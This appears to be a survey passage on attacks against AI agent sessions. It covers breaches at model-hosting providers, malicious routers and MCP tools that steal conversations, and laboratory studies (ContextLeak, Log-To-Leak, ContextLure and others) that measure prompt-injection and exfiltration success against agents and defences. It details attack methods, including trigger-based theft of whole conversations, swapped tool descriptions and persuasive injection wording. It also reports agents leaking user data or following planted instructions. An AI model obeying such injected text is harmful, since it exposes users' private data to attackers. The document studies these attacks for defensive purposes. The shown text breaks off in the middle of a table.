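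The largest theft happened in late October. Dragos had sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one provider during a few short periods, each key in a single request. The attacker stole every request, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attacker was probably copying requests as they arrived, though the provider has not confirmed this.

If that is right, the attacker could read sessions as they came in. Live access would also explain how the attackers at the other two breached providers took some requests that customers had marked "Zero Data Retention". This privacy setting is meant to stop a provider from storing a request after processing it, but it doesn't stop an intruder from copying the request on arrival.

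Other hosting companies disclosed breaches of their own in November 2026, and these differ in what the intruder could see:

- NEAR AI (2026) reported that an intruder had used a flaw in its model-serving software to run code on one of its servers. The intruder took the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents on an older system. On November 8, they could also have watched users' requests as the server processed them, including requests in the company's confidential mode.
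- Together AI's *Security event* concerns prompts that customers had sent in June and July. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, explains that one of the company's AI coding agents had published a credential on GitHub. With it, an intruder downloaded samples that the company had saved for software testing. The samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.
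- Fireworks AI disclosed a breach that exposed some users' chats with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking product, as Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reported. Those users had dealt with Notion and may never have heard of Fireworks.

Some of the outsiders in Dragos's study could read sessions without breaking in. On one open marketplace, sellers offered models at the lowest price, switched on request logging and collected what customers sent. KBY Technologies describes one person on a home connection in France who took the passwords from two prompts and tried to log in to a server with them, typing each attempt by hand. Dragos also found a router that was quietly forwarding some requests to this marketplace. Its operator said the forwarding had stopped.

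Dragos separately accused an unnamed Chinese AI lab of opening the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one of these prompts, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the link's first eight characters, so whoever shared it must have had a stored copy.

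Companies can also open links for a less sinister reason, such as security monitoring. The Chinese company MiniMax said on November 24 that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some requests and automatically visited some of them, according to anoni.net's *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). This included requests marked for Zero Data Retention. MiniMax said it had found no sign that prompts or replies reached third parties, apart from the visits to those addresses, and that it had switched the system off on the routes involved.

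OpenRouter, a large router that connects customers to many of these hosting companies, dropped three of them in response. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says it also withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints (each endpoint is one provider's service for one model), some only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

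### Tools, plugins and browser extensions

A tool can read less of a session than a router can, because it normally receives only the arguments of its own calls. In April 2025, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated a way around this limit in *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*. A malicious MCP server offers a tool whose description tells the model to send it the entire conversation once a certain phrase appears. The example phrase was "thank you", which most users eventually type. An attacker could instead use text that looks like a bank account number as the trigger, so that the model sends the conversation only when it probably contains valuable data.

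The sample description also told the model to obey any instructions the tool returned, so the server could have read the conversation and replied with an injection tailored to it, all within one tool call. Trail of Bits demonstrated only the theft. It did not name the application it attacked or give a success rate, so the work shows that the method can succeed but not how often.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated a related attack the same month on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server that offered a "fact of the day" tool. The tool's description was harmless when the user first approved it. On a later launch, the server replaced the description with instructions to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker and attach the user's chat history.

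The agent never had to call the malicious tool, because the tool's description was already in the context. Cursor showed the user the outgoing message for approval, but the stolen text was far to the right of the visible greeting, where few people would scroll. Isolating the malicious server's code would not have prevented the theft, because the trusted WhatsApp server sent the message.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs used no malicious server and instead sent the user a WhatsApp message. The wording from the first attack failed until the researchers made the message imitate the end of a record in the WhatsApp tool's output. The agent then leaked the user's contacts. The attack depended on knowing the format of the surrounding text, but the researchers didn't need to read the victim's session to learn it, because anyone who installs the same tool can see its output format.

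In a simpler, real incident from September 2025, an MCP server that sent email through the Postmark service contained a backdoor that copied the agent's outgoing emails to an attacker. The attacker got the emails but not the conversation that produced them, and didn't need to trick the model, because an email tool has to receive the emails it sends.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an MCP feature called sampling, which lets a server send prompts for the agent program to run on the user's model. In demonstrations on an unnamed coding assistant, a malicious server with a code-summarising tool added hidden requests to its prompts. One made the model write a long story at the user's expense, and another made the assistant save a file without the user's knowledge. A third planted an instruction in the conversation that made the assistant answer later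 questions in pirate speech.

In these demonstrations, the server wrote into a session. It saw the code it had to summarise and the model's answers to the server's prompts, but the researchers did not show it reading the rest of the conversation. They recommend that agent programs block sampling requests from accessing the conversation history.

Plugins can have far more access than this, because they may run code on the user's computer. Marketplaces try to keep them safe by reviewing one version and recording its identifier, so that agents install only that version. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* described a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI installed plugins. The agents requested the approved version but never checked that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could return different code, which the agent then installed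 without any action by the user.

Such a plugin could read whatever the agent could reach, including the session. AIR sells protection against malicious plugins, so it has a reason to stress the danger. It presents Plugin4Shell as a flaw its researchers found rather than an attack they caught. In an earlier test, its researchers published a malicious skill and gained control of more than 26,000 agents, which suggests that people install add-ons without much checking.

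Browser extensions are another possible way to read agent sessions, because an extension with permission to read a web page can read a chat displayed on it. An extension may also be able to use an agent that has wider access than the extension does. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that Manifold Security demonstrated this on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waited for a click before starting one of nine built-in tasks but didn't check that the click came from a person. Another extension could fake the click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.

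### What attackers did with what they read

The thieves that Dragos tracked targeted cloud accounts. They tested some keys within hours, searched storage for more secrets, tried to turn on AI models at the account holder's expense and tried to create new users to keep their access. None of this involved the agent whose prompt they had stolen. An attacker can use a key immediately, but an injection works only if the attacker can get it into a session and the agent follows it.

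Session theft is much better documented than the use of stolen sessions to write later injections. Malicious routers come closest to the latter, because they can read a session before tampering with a reply. Two routers in the survey by Liu and colleagues used triggers to help them avoid detection, but a trigger that controls when a router acts is cruder than an injection written for one user's task. Trail of Bits warned that stolen conversations could help attackers write convincing phishing messages, but cited no case of this.

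This gap in the record is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Dragos's bait raised an alarm when someone used a key or opened a link. A thief who used the same prompt to write a better injection would not have set off that alarm, and the test prompts had no real user to attack. A victim would also have trouble recognising the attack, because a well-fitted injection looks like an ordinary email or tool result and doesn't show that its author had read the session.

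A thief who downloads last month's prompts can't alter those sessions, and any markers in the prompts won't work in later sessions if the defence generates new ones each time. The prompts may still reveal the user's regular tasks, tools and suppliers, which would help the thief write an injection for a future session. The thief would need another way to deliver it, such as an email.

| Route | Evidence | What the outsider can read | When | Can they also write into the session? |
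|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious API router | Survey of live services (Liu and colleagues) | Every request and reply it carries | Live | Yes, and they can replace the model's tool calls |
| Reseller that logs requests | Survey of live services (KBY Technologies) | Every request sent to that seller | Live or later, from logs | Yes, if they alter the replies they pass back |
| Intruder at a hosting company | Real incidents (Moore; NEAR AI) | Requests arriving at the affected servers | Live | Only if they can alter traffic as well as copy it |
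| Theft of stored prompts or logs | Real incidents (Together AI; NEAR AI) | Saved prompts or chat history | Afterwards | No |
| MCP server that requests the conversation | Demonstration (Trail of Bits) | The conversation so far, including tool results | When the trigger appears | Yes, through tool descriptions and results |
| MCP server that misuses another tool | Demonstration (Invariant Labs) | WhatsApp history in the context | When the agent sends a message | Yes, through tool descriptions |
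| Backdoored Postmark server | Real incident | Emails the agent sends | At each sending | Yes, through tool results |
| MCP sampling | Demonstration (Unit 42) | Material given to the tool and answers to its prompts | During a tool call | Yes |
| Swapped coding plugin | Demonstration (AIR) | Potentially anything the agent can reach | From installation | Yes |
| Browser extension that fakes clicks | Demonstration (Constantin) | Gmail, Docs and Calendar, through the assistant | When it fakes a click | Only by starting built-in tasks |

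## Laboratory measurements of context theft by tools and neighbouring agents

Trail of Bits showed that a malicious MCP server could obtain a whole conversation, but did not measure how often the attack would work. Several laboratory studies from 2025 and 2026 measured the success rate of such attacks. In the test where the attack worked most often, more than nine in ten agents gave an attacker's tool an almost exact copy of the user's request. Rates were much lower in other tests, and nearly all the experiments on malicious tools began with the tool already installed.

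### Why the agent has to hand the session over

A tool normally receives only the arguments of its own calls, so it can't see the user's prompt or the agent's earlier steps unless the agent includes them (Hu, Jia and colleagues, *MalTool*, 2026).

A tool that runs on the user's own computer inherits the agent's access to files, which gives it a second source of information. These files often include the agent's long-term memory, its reference documents and the user's passwords. Stricter file permissions can block this access, but they don't protect the current conversation if the model sends it to the tool.

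A tool's author writes its name, description and list of accepted arguments, so an attacker who supplies a tool can try to steal the session's contents through wording alone. Even ordinary arguments can leak information. *IntentMiner* (2025) deals with intermediaries that follow the protocol correctly but analyse the tool calls to infer what the user wants.

### ContextLeak

*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for context theft by a malicious tool. The agent must select the tool, it must pass its context to the tool as arguments, and the tool's code must send those arguments to the attacker. An attacker can meet the third condition with ordinary programming. Earlier attacks had concentrated on getting a tool selected, so Jia and colleagues tried to meet the first two conditions together.

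Their attacker knows which agent product the victim uses and can run a private copy of it. The attacker doesn't know the victim's request, conversation or other tools, and needn't know which model the agent runs on. The attacker therefore has to write the tool's description without seeing the victim's session, and can read that session only if the theft succeeds.

To give the attacker something to practise on, Jia and colleagues simulated 800 users with requests from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks. The requests covered ten fields, including email, finance and medicine. Each user had three to five ordinary tools and three rounds of earlier conversation, which GPT-4o had invented. The researchers then trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning to write tool names and descriptions. Each attempt received a reward:

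$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell & \text{if the agent selected the tool} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *ℓ* measures how closely the length of the stolen text matches the original, and *s* measures how closely the words match:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Lev}(C, A)}{\max(|C|, |A|)}$$

*C* is the context the attacker wants and *A* is what the agent passed to the tool. Lev is the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, so an exact copy gives *s* = 1. The reward pushed the attacking model towards descriptions that made the tool look like a sensible default and the extra information seem necessary for accurate results. The descriptions did not openly order the agent to leak anything.

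Jia and colleagues then tested the finished tools on 200 new simulated users, whose requests, conversations and tool lists did not appear in the practice set. They measured recovery with an edit-distance score that uses the same formula as *s*, and averaged it only over users whose agents had selected the tool. The last column below counts all other users as zero, which better estimates what an attacker would get from everyone who had installed the tool.

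| What the attacker wanted | Victim's agent | Tool selected | Edit-distance score when selected | Score over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | Qwen-3-8B | 92% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Conversation history | Qwen-3-8B | 89% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Conversation history | GPT-5.1 | 67% | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Conversation history | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 0.77 | 0.17 |

When the target was the list of installed tools, agents selected the malicious tool for 86% of users, and the attacker then recovered an average of 65% of the tool names.

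A malicious tool can be selected often and still do poorly at stealing the context. Jia and colleagues adapted ToolHijacker, an earlier attack on tool selection, to the same test. When the target was conversation history, agents selected its tool for 83% of users, nearly as often as ContextLeak's, but ToolHijacker's edit-distance score was only 0.54.

The first two rows show the attacker's best case, since the victims' agents used the same small open model that the attacker had practised on. When the target was the prompt, agents using six other models selected the malicious tool for 60% to 82% of users. The Claude Code result is the closest to a real product. Its selection rate may be lower partly because the malicious tool was one of 20, and Jia and colleagues found elsewhere that adding ordinary tools made theft harder. The test can't separate this effect from differences in the model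 or the agent program.

The experiment did not measure how many people would install such a tool, and it used short, synthetic conversations. The success rate hardly changed when Jia and colleagues varied the number of rounds, but real sessions also contain tool results, which this attack mostly missed. The agent usually called the malicious tool first and called no others, so there were no earlier results to steal. In the bill-paying example, the attacker would learn that the user wanted to pay an electricity bill, but not the amount or the account number.

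PromptGuard, Data Sentinel, PromptArmor and the description checker in Ant Group's MCPScan each missed at least 97% of 200 malicious tools when tested against ContextLeak, though they rarely flagged harmless ones. Data Sentinel, the detector with the hidden key, missed all 200. These detectors mostly look for injected instructions, and a description of why a tool needs a complete request may contain nothing that looks like an injected instruction.

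Models trained to resist injection gave mixed results. With an unprotected Llama-3-8B model, agents selected the malicious tool for 43% of users when the attack targeted the prompt. Two training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, reduced this to 8% and 10%, while a third, Meta-SecAlign, left it at 42%. Jia and colleagues argue that StruQ and SecAlign worked mainly by making the model worse at using tools. Their figures only partly support this. The quality of tool-call arguments fell, but correct tool selection fell only from 18% to 15% with StruQ and 17% with SecAlign, while the attack's success rate fell much more. A bigger problem is that the unprotected model chose the right tool only 18% of the time, so the test doesn't show what either method would do for a competent agent.

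### Stealing what other tools return

An attacker can get more data by having the agent call the malicious tool later. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a malicious MCP server with a tool description instructing the agent to log its work after finishing the user's task. The log had four fields, none of which the attacker could see before the logging call: the user's request, the name of the last server the agent had used, that server's response, and the answer the agent was about to give.

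Hu and colleagues ran 555 requests on five real MCP servers, including GitHub and PayPal, with four models. In the 18 combinations of model and server that could make valid tool calls, the agent made the extra call in 63% to 100% of runs. When it did, 77% to 96% of the fields were accurate. In the bill-paying example, this attack could capture both the request and the bank's confirmation, even though the bank's server never communicates with the attacker's.

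In 16 of the 18 combinations, the agent's task completion rate changed by less than seven percentage points, so most users would have got their work done as usual. GPT-5 was the exception. It made the logging call every time on GitHub and on the mapping service Mapbox, but it completed far fewer tasks than normal, which a user might notice. On GitHub, its completion rate fell from 72% to 51%.

Success depended heavily on how the tool's description was worded. On GitHub with GPT-4o, the best description that only told the agent to call the tool worked 12% of the time. Adding when to call it, a reason, and a statement that the call was compulsory raised this to 67%. An attacker can refine the wording without knowing anything about a particular victim.

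Existing defences did little to reduce the attack's average success rate of 63% in the same setting. A reminder in the prompt lowered it to 60%, having another model check the tool descriptions lowered it to 55%, and IPIGuard, which checks the dependencies between tool calls, lowered it to 60%. A separate detector caught 91 of 100 malicious descriptions but also flagged 86% of harmless ones, which would make it unusable.

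A tool can also target a particular neighbour. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes malicious tools that attach themselves to popular ones by offering to help with them. One might offer to format a search request, and another to check a result for errors. The agent then calls the malicious tool just before or after the popular one and gives it the data to process. For example, a tool that claimed to check a location for a flight search obtained the user's home address, because its arguments included the user's current location.

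Li and colleagues built a program called Chord to measure how common this weakness was. For each target, Chord wrote a malicious companion tool, invented suitable tasks and ran them with a GPT-4o agent. It made five attempts with the malicious tool before the target and five with it after.

Chord was tested on 66 real tools from the LangChain and LlamaIndex collections and got a companion tool into the workflow of 50 (75%). It collected data related to 48 (72%) and altered the inputs or outputs of 45 (68%). A tool counted as vulnerable if at least one of five attempts succeeded, so these percentages are not attack success rates. In a sample of ten vulnerable tools, individual attempts to collect data succeeded a little under half the time.

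The same access let the malicious tool change what the agent did next. A malicious companion to a stock-price tool could raise the reported price by 10%, and in one run the agent looked up Nike instead of Netflix. False data was enough to do this, so the attacker didn't have to put an instruction in the tool's output.

Li and colleagues tried four defences on the ten-tool sample, and data collection still succeeded between 40% and 61% of the time. One defence, based on a design called AirGapAgent, removes arguments that the task doesn't need, but it failed because the stolen data appeared relevant to the task. Removing unneeded tools worked best at keeping the malicious tool out, but sometimes removed the legitimate tool too.

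### Disclosure through honest tools

An agent can send out private data even if none of its tools is malicious. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a profile containing a person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked them to prepare a product offer. In most sessions, the attacker claimed in an untrusted memo that the offer tool needed these details, for instance to satisfy an audit. The attacker wrote only the memo and could not alter the tool, which had fields where the details would fit.

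The experiment combined six levels of pressure with four privacy policies and ran each combination once on five models, making 120 sessions. The agent put at least one protected detail into the tool's arguments in 60 of them. When it disclosed anything, it disclosed 3.25 of the four details on average. Stricter policies helped:

| Privacy policy given to the agent | Sessions with disclosure |
|---|---|
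| None | 20 of 30 |
| General instruction to share as little as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Explicit ban on sending the four details | 14 of 30 |
| Explicit ban that overrides memos and claims of authority | 8 of 30 |

Under the strictest policy, neither DeepSeek model disclosed anything, while the three Claude models disclosed information in 8 of 18 sessions. How well a written rule works can therefore depend on the model.

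The differences between models are less certain than the overall rates suggest. Those rates ranged from 21% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the researchers could read the tool arguments in only 14 of Haiku's 24 sessions. Haiku disclosed data in five of those 14, or 36%. The researchers also didn't report the results by level of pressure, and the lowest level had no memo. Some of the disclosures may therefore have been ordinary oversharing, with no attacker involved.

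Dong and colleagues recorded the proposed calls without running them, so no data left the test computer. In a real attack, the details would go to whoever operates the tool, and the memo's author would benefit only if they could read what the tool received. Even a company that runs its tool honestly could end up holding data the user never meant to share.

Dong and colleagues also built a monitor that compares each argument in a proposed call with a record of where the data came from and where it may go. In a small replay test, it blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all three permitted ones. It detects exact copies and a few registered conversions, such as an income turned into a product tier, but it could miss a paraphrase.

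### Intercepted messages between agents

Some systems divide a job among several agents, which send one another instructions and results. *AgentLeak* (2026) examined 4,979 runs in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and found a leakage rate for private data of 69% in messages between agents, compared with 27% in final outputs. An attacker who can read the messages may therefore learn private information that doesn't appear in the answer, and a company that checks only the answers would miss the leak. A prototype filter on internal channels reduced leakage there from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task success fell by 4.7 percentage points.

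*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can read and manipulate the messages sent to one agent. The attacker knows the overall task but not how the agents are connected or which models they use, and can't tamper with the other agents or their tools. An attacking model reads each intercepted message, judges how well its previous instruction worked, and writes a new one for the targeted agent. That agent's replies then spread the attack to the other agents.

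Most of the tests used GPT-4o and groups of three to six agents. The attacker got the group to add an unwanted file-scanning function to its code in 73% to 99% of cases, depending on the framework and how the agents were connected. It succeeded less often at getting the group to change its answers to multiple-choice questions (41% to 93%), perhaps because other agents could see that the answers were wrong. The attacker made the group refuse to do its job in 64% to 99% of cases.

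The attacker's success depended on its position in the discussion as well as its access. In one group of three agents that could all talk to one another, the attacker changed the group's answers 44% of the time by intercepting messages to the second speaker and 95% of the time by intercepting messages to the third. Intercepting later messages leaves the other agents less time to object and probably gives the attacker more of the discussion to read.

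He et al. also attacked two existing systems that organise agents like a software company. In MetaGPT, where each agent passes its work to the next, the attack succeeded at least 76% of the time whichever agent it targeted. In ChatDev, it never succeeded when it targeted the agents playing the chief executive and chief product officer, but it succeeded 45% to 69% of the time when it targeted the two agents involved in coding. ChatDev sets a goal and an expected output for each phase, which leaves an early agent little room to introduce something unrelated.

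These results show that controlling one agent's incoming messages can be enough to control the group's output. It's unclear how much of that control came from reading the messages, because the researchers didn't test an attacker who could write to the victim without reading anything. More persuasive prompts for the attacking model also raised success from 14% to 44% in one setting.

*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) develops a similar attack in which a trained model plans its tampering over several rounds. It points out that agents often communicate without strong checks on who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Such checks would stop an outsider from changing messages in transit, but a compromised agent could still send harmful messages under its own name.

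### Shared memory and stored plans

Agents can also pass information through a shared store, which may hold data from several users and last longer than one session. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for systems with several users, measured how often information became visible to someone who shouldn't have seen it. A memory design with a shared store halved the number of messages between agents and helped them complete more of their work. But the overall rate of these violations rose from 11% to 36.5%, mostly because of the shared store. The rate was 10% in a design with only private memory.

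The violations in that comparison arose from how the system shared information, so a compromised agent with access to the store might not need to trick anyone. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which dividing the store by user, or checking who owned each record, blocked leaks between users. It also describes agents that passed harmful goals to others through shared files after researchers had disabled their memory, so protecting the store alone may not be enough.

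An attacker who can write to an agent's stored context may have more influence than one who can only plant text on a web page. *Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two web-browsing agents, Agent-E and Browser-use, both running on GPT-4o. Agent-E stores a plan of its upcoming steps, and Browser-use stores a record of its past actions. The attacker could add text to that plan or record but could not change the user's request, the system prompt or the web pages.

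Patlan and colleagues protected two browsing agents, Agent-E and Browser-use, with safety instructions and with tags marking outside content as data. These measures made injections from web pages much less successful against Agent-E. For 45 browsing tasks, a model then read the agent's current progress and wrote an addition to its stored context, designed to make the agent send the user's name, address and date of birth to an outside site. A single addition still succeeded 46% of the time against Agent-E and 63% against Browser-use. The tags probably didn't help because an agent has no reason to treat its own plan as outside content.

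Those rates came from added text that led step by step from the user's task to the theft. Added text that was only on the same topic succeeded 21% of the time against Agent-E and 31% against Browser-use. The comparison varied how well the text fitted the task but not how much of the session the attacker could see, so it doesn't measure how well an attacker who couldn't see the session could have done by guessing the task.

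## Experiments that vary what the attacker knows

The most direct way to measure how much reading the session helps an attacker is to vary how much of it the same attacker sees and change nothing else. Very few researchers have run such an experiment, and the smallest one changed only two names.

In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) attacked a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo's simulated bank. They adapted AgentDojo's standard injection into a request to email the user's personal data to an outside address, then varied how the injection referred to the user and the model.

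| Names in the message | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None ("the user", "the model") | 12.7% |
| Wrong user name | 11.1% |
| Wrong model name | 11.1% |
| Correct user name | 15.8% |
| Correct model name | 14.3% |
| Both names correct | 16.8% |

Only the user's name is session content, since an attacker can often find out which model a product uses without seeing anyone's session. Knowing the name gave the attacker an advantage of 3.1 percentage points over writing "the user" and 4.7 points over guessing wrong, so an attacker who couldn't see the session would have done better writing "the user" than guessing a name.

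These differences are small. The main experiment combined 16 user tasks with four injections, and if the test of names used the same 64 combinations, getting both names right produced only two or three more successes. A name is also about the least an attacker could learn from reading a session.

### ContextLure: one fact from an earlier conversation

Han and colleagues gave their attacker a whole conversation to read. They based the conversations for ContextLure on public collections of customer-service and similar dialogues, selecting cases in which the user's problem was still unresolved at the end. They then used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to turn each case into an exchange of five short messages between an assistant and a user. They did not give the model the attacker's goal or the benchmark task that the agent would later carry out.

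The attacker is also a language model. It starts with a fixed goal, such as a transfer to a certain account, and searches the conversation for facts that might support that goal. The facts fall into six groups: events and deadlines, available resources, the user's preferences, the people involved, the progress of the task and the user's own aim. The attacker must be able to point to the words in the conversation that support each fact.

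The attacker then picks one fact. Han and colleagues compared picking at random, favoring events about the user, and favoring events about the task. Finally, the attacker writes its one message, citing the fact. The attacker can make the action sound important (the "Strategic" style), press for speed ("Time-Sensitive"), or claim that something will go wrong without the action ("Critical").

The message is harder to dismiss because the transfer it mentions did fail, and the agent can confirm this by looking back through the conversation. But a failed transfer doesn't authorise anyone to change the recipient, and an agent can miss this if it only checks whether the message is accurate.

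### How much of the gain came from reading

An attacker who hasn't read the agent's context can still write an urgent, persuasive message, so Han and colleagues tested the fact and the persuasive rewriting separately on AgentDojo, with no defence in place.

| | No fact from the conversation | One fact from the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Default wording | 24.6% | 29.5% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 38.0% | 44.6% |

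Adding the fact raised success by 4.9 points with the default wording and by 6.6 points with the persuasive rewriting. The rewriting raised success by 13.4 points without the fact and by 15.1 points with it. On these figures, the rewriting helped about two and a half times as much as the fact did, and an attacker who cannot read the agent's context can still use it.

Han and colleagues report these four rates without case counts or margins of error, so the gain from reading could be partly noise. They also didn't test a blind attacker who invents a plausible fact, such as a recent payment problem. Their attacker without a fact wrote a persuasive message that cited nothing, but a real one could guess, and some guesses would be right. The test of names suggests that wrong guesses make an attack less effective, but nobody has measured this effect for this kind of message.

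A second set of results also suggests that wording matters. Han and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the victim's model, kept the chosen fact in the message, and changed only the style. Across all 272 records, success rose from 19% with plain wording to 48% with the Strategic style.

On the same model, the attacker's choice of fact hardly mattered. Averaged over the three persuasive styles, attacks succeeded 44% of the time with a randomly chosen fact, and 44% and 45% of the time with the two deliberate methods of choosing one. The choice mattered more on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With the Time-Sensitive style, the attack succeeded 84% of the time with a fact about the task, 42% with a random fact and 38% with a fact about the user. The best result therefore required a particular kind of fact and a particular style, and occurred on only one of the two models.

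Han and colleagues compared the full attack with a plain message that used neither the conversation nor the rewriting, and they give margins of error for this comparison. On 74 matched AgentDojo cases, the Time-Sensitive style raised the success rate by 14.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 28.4. The other two styles made almost no difference. On 198 InjecAgent cases, all three styles raised the success rate by 40 to 47 points. Because the full attack used both the conversation and the rewriting, these results can't show how much of the gain came from reading the conversation.

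### Rivals that had not seen the conversation

Han and colleagues also compared ContextLure with the benchmarks' supplied injections and four other attacks, each of which relies on a different kind of knowledge:

- In *AgentVigil* (2025), the attacker can use the agent as an ordinary customer would. It tries many variations of an injection and learns only whether each one succeeded.
- *IterInject* (2026) also describes repeated attempts, with feedback from the victim agent that the attacker uses to revise the text.
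- Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, have the attacker run a private copy of the agent and read the traffic between that copy and its model. The attacker does not intercept anything during the real attack.
- Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, imitate the markers that separate system, user and tool messages in a particular model's input. Their attacker cannot see the user's request or the agent's prompts.

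None of these designs requires reading the victim's earlier conversation, and Han and colleagues do not describe providing it. MUZZLE comes closest to an attacker who can read the context because it rehearses the task, which reveals much of what a live session would. *Conartist* (2026) adapted MUZZLE to other benchmarks and had it run each legitimate task once without an injection before attacking.

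| Attack | Success on AgentDojo | Success on InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied injections | 20.3% | 40.8% |
| AgentVigil | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| IterInject | 24.0% | 58.2% |
| MUZZLE | 30.2% | 80.4% |
| ChatInject | 32.3% | 85.8% |
| ContextLure | 33.8% | 87.3% |

ContextLure came first on both benchmarks but beat ChatInject by only 1.5 points on each. In the part of InjecAgent that tests direct harm, ChatInject did slightly better, 81.7% to 81.0%. An attacker who knew the model's message format but nothing about the session did almost as well as one who had read the earlier conversation.

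Reading the context could help an attacker by more than this 1.5-point difference, because the two attacks work differently and an attacker with both kinds of knowledge could combine them. Han and colleagues did not test that combination. Their comparison shows that an attack that reads the context isn't automatically much stronger than the best blind attacks.

The paper's abstract gives ContextLure's success rate on AgentDojo as 67.4%, but in the results table the overall attack success rate is 33.8%, and 67.4% is the utility under attack. The abstract's figure seems to come from the wrong column. Its figure for InjecAgent, 87.3%, matches the table.

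The 33.8% figure is also for a single victim model, Qwen3.5-27B. On the other three models in the comparison, ContextLure's success rate on AgentDojo ranged from 11.2% for GLM-5.1 to 41.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The rate varied even more between settings. On Qwen3.5-27B, the attack succeeded 74.7% of the time in the banking setting and 21.1% in the office workspace.

### ContextLure against five defences

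Han and colleagues repeated the test of facts and rewriting with five defences. Two, a prompt-injection (PI) detector and the commercial product Lakera Guard, scan incoming text for injections. The other three change the prompt. Instructional prevention adds a warning about injections, data delimiting puts markers around outside text, and user-instruction repetition states the user's request again.

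| Defence | Default injection | Fact only | Rewriting only | Fact and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 29.5% | 38.0% | 44.6% |
| Data delimiting | 5.2% | 11.6% | 22.1% | 27.6% |
| User-instruction repetition | 2.3% | 13.3% | 23.6% | 21.6% |
| Instructional prevention | 5.8% | 13.9% | 12.8% | 19.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 3.1% | 8.0% | 18.9% | 16.5% |
| PI detector | 1.9% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 6.2% |

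Testing only the default injection would make most of these defences look far better than they are. Repeating the user's instruction cut the default injection's success by 91%, but the full attack's by only 52%. For data delimiting, the reductions were 79% and 38%. Only the PI detector did nearly as well against the full attack as against the default.

Most of that loss of protection doesn't require reading the session. Under user-instruction repetition and Lakera Guard, the persuasive message did slightly better without the fact than with it. Under the other three defences, the fact added between 1.6 and 6.6 points. Instructional prevention was the only defence under which the fact helped more than the rewriting, perhaps because its warning makes a model more likely to treat urgent language as a sign of an attack. These rates come without margins of error, so small differences between them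 may be due to chance.

The PI detector's 6.2% may come with a large loss of utility in other settings. In this test, the detector raised utility under the full attack from 18.5% to 28.2%. But when Chang and colleagues tested a detector of this kind against ChatInject, it lowered utility. It often flagged harmless text and removed the entire tool output each time, which frequently left the agent with nothing to work on. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that a detector substantially lowered utility on their larger set of banking tasks.

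ContextLure's attacker had read only the earlier conversation, so it had not seen any markers around the tool results and could not copy them. The 27.6% figure for data delimiting therefore measures how persuasive the message was to a model that used delimiters. An attacker who had read the markers might do better.

### What the ContextLure attacker did not see

ContextLure's attacker saw only a small part of the context. It read five invented messages, which contained no tool results because the agent ran no tools. It did not see the system prompt, the tool list or any session secret, all of which an API router would have.

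The earlier conversation may also have been unrelated to the task in progress, because the model that wrote it was not told what the task would be. In the bill-paying example, the attacker might have read a chat about a delayed parcel and tried to use it to justify a bank transfer. An attacker who sees the agent's search for an electricity bill through a tool knows less about the user but more about what the agent is doing. ContextLure's results may therefore understate what an attacker could gain from reading the current task.

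Other features of the test could have made the attack look stronger. Real conversations are longer and messier, and a useful fact may be harder to find in them. Han and colleagues also excluded some runs with unresolved errors from their calculations. They always cut off the attacker's view at the same point in the conversation, so they didn't test whether reading more would have helped.

### Knowing the exact task

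*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* comes closest to directly comparing blind and informed attackers. The paper, by three researchers at ETH Zurich, tests the same automated search with and without knowledge of the user's task. In this search, an attacking model writes several injections, a second model scores the agent's responses, and the attacking model revises the most promising injections.

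The informed attacker knew the user's exact task and the data in the agent's environment, and it developed an injection for that one case. The task-blind attacker practised on 18 combinations of user task and attacker goal to develop a single piece of text to put around any malicious instruction. The researchers then tested both attackers on 80 combinations.

| Attacking model | Victim model | Knew the exact task | Did not know the task |
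|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B | 44.6% | 45.2% |
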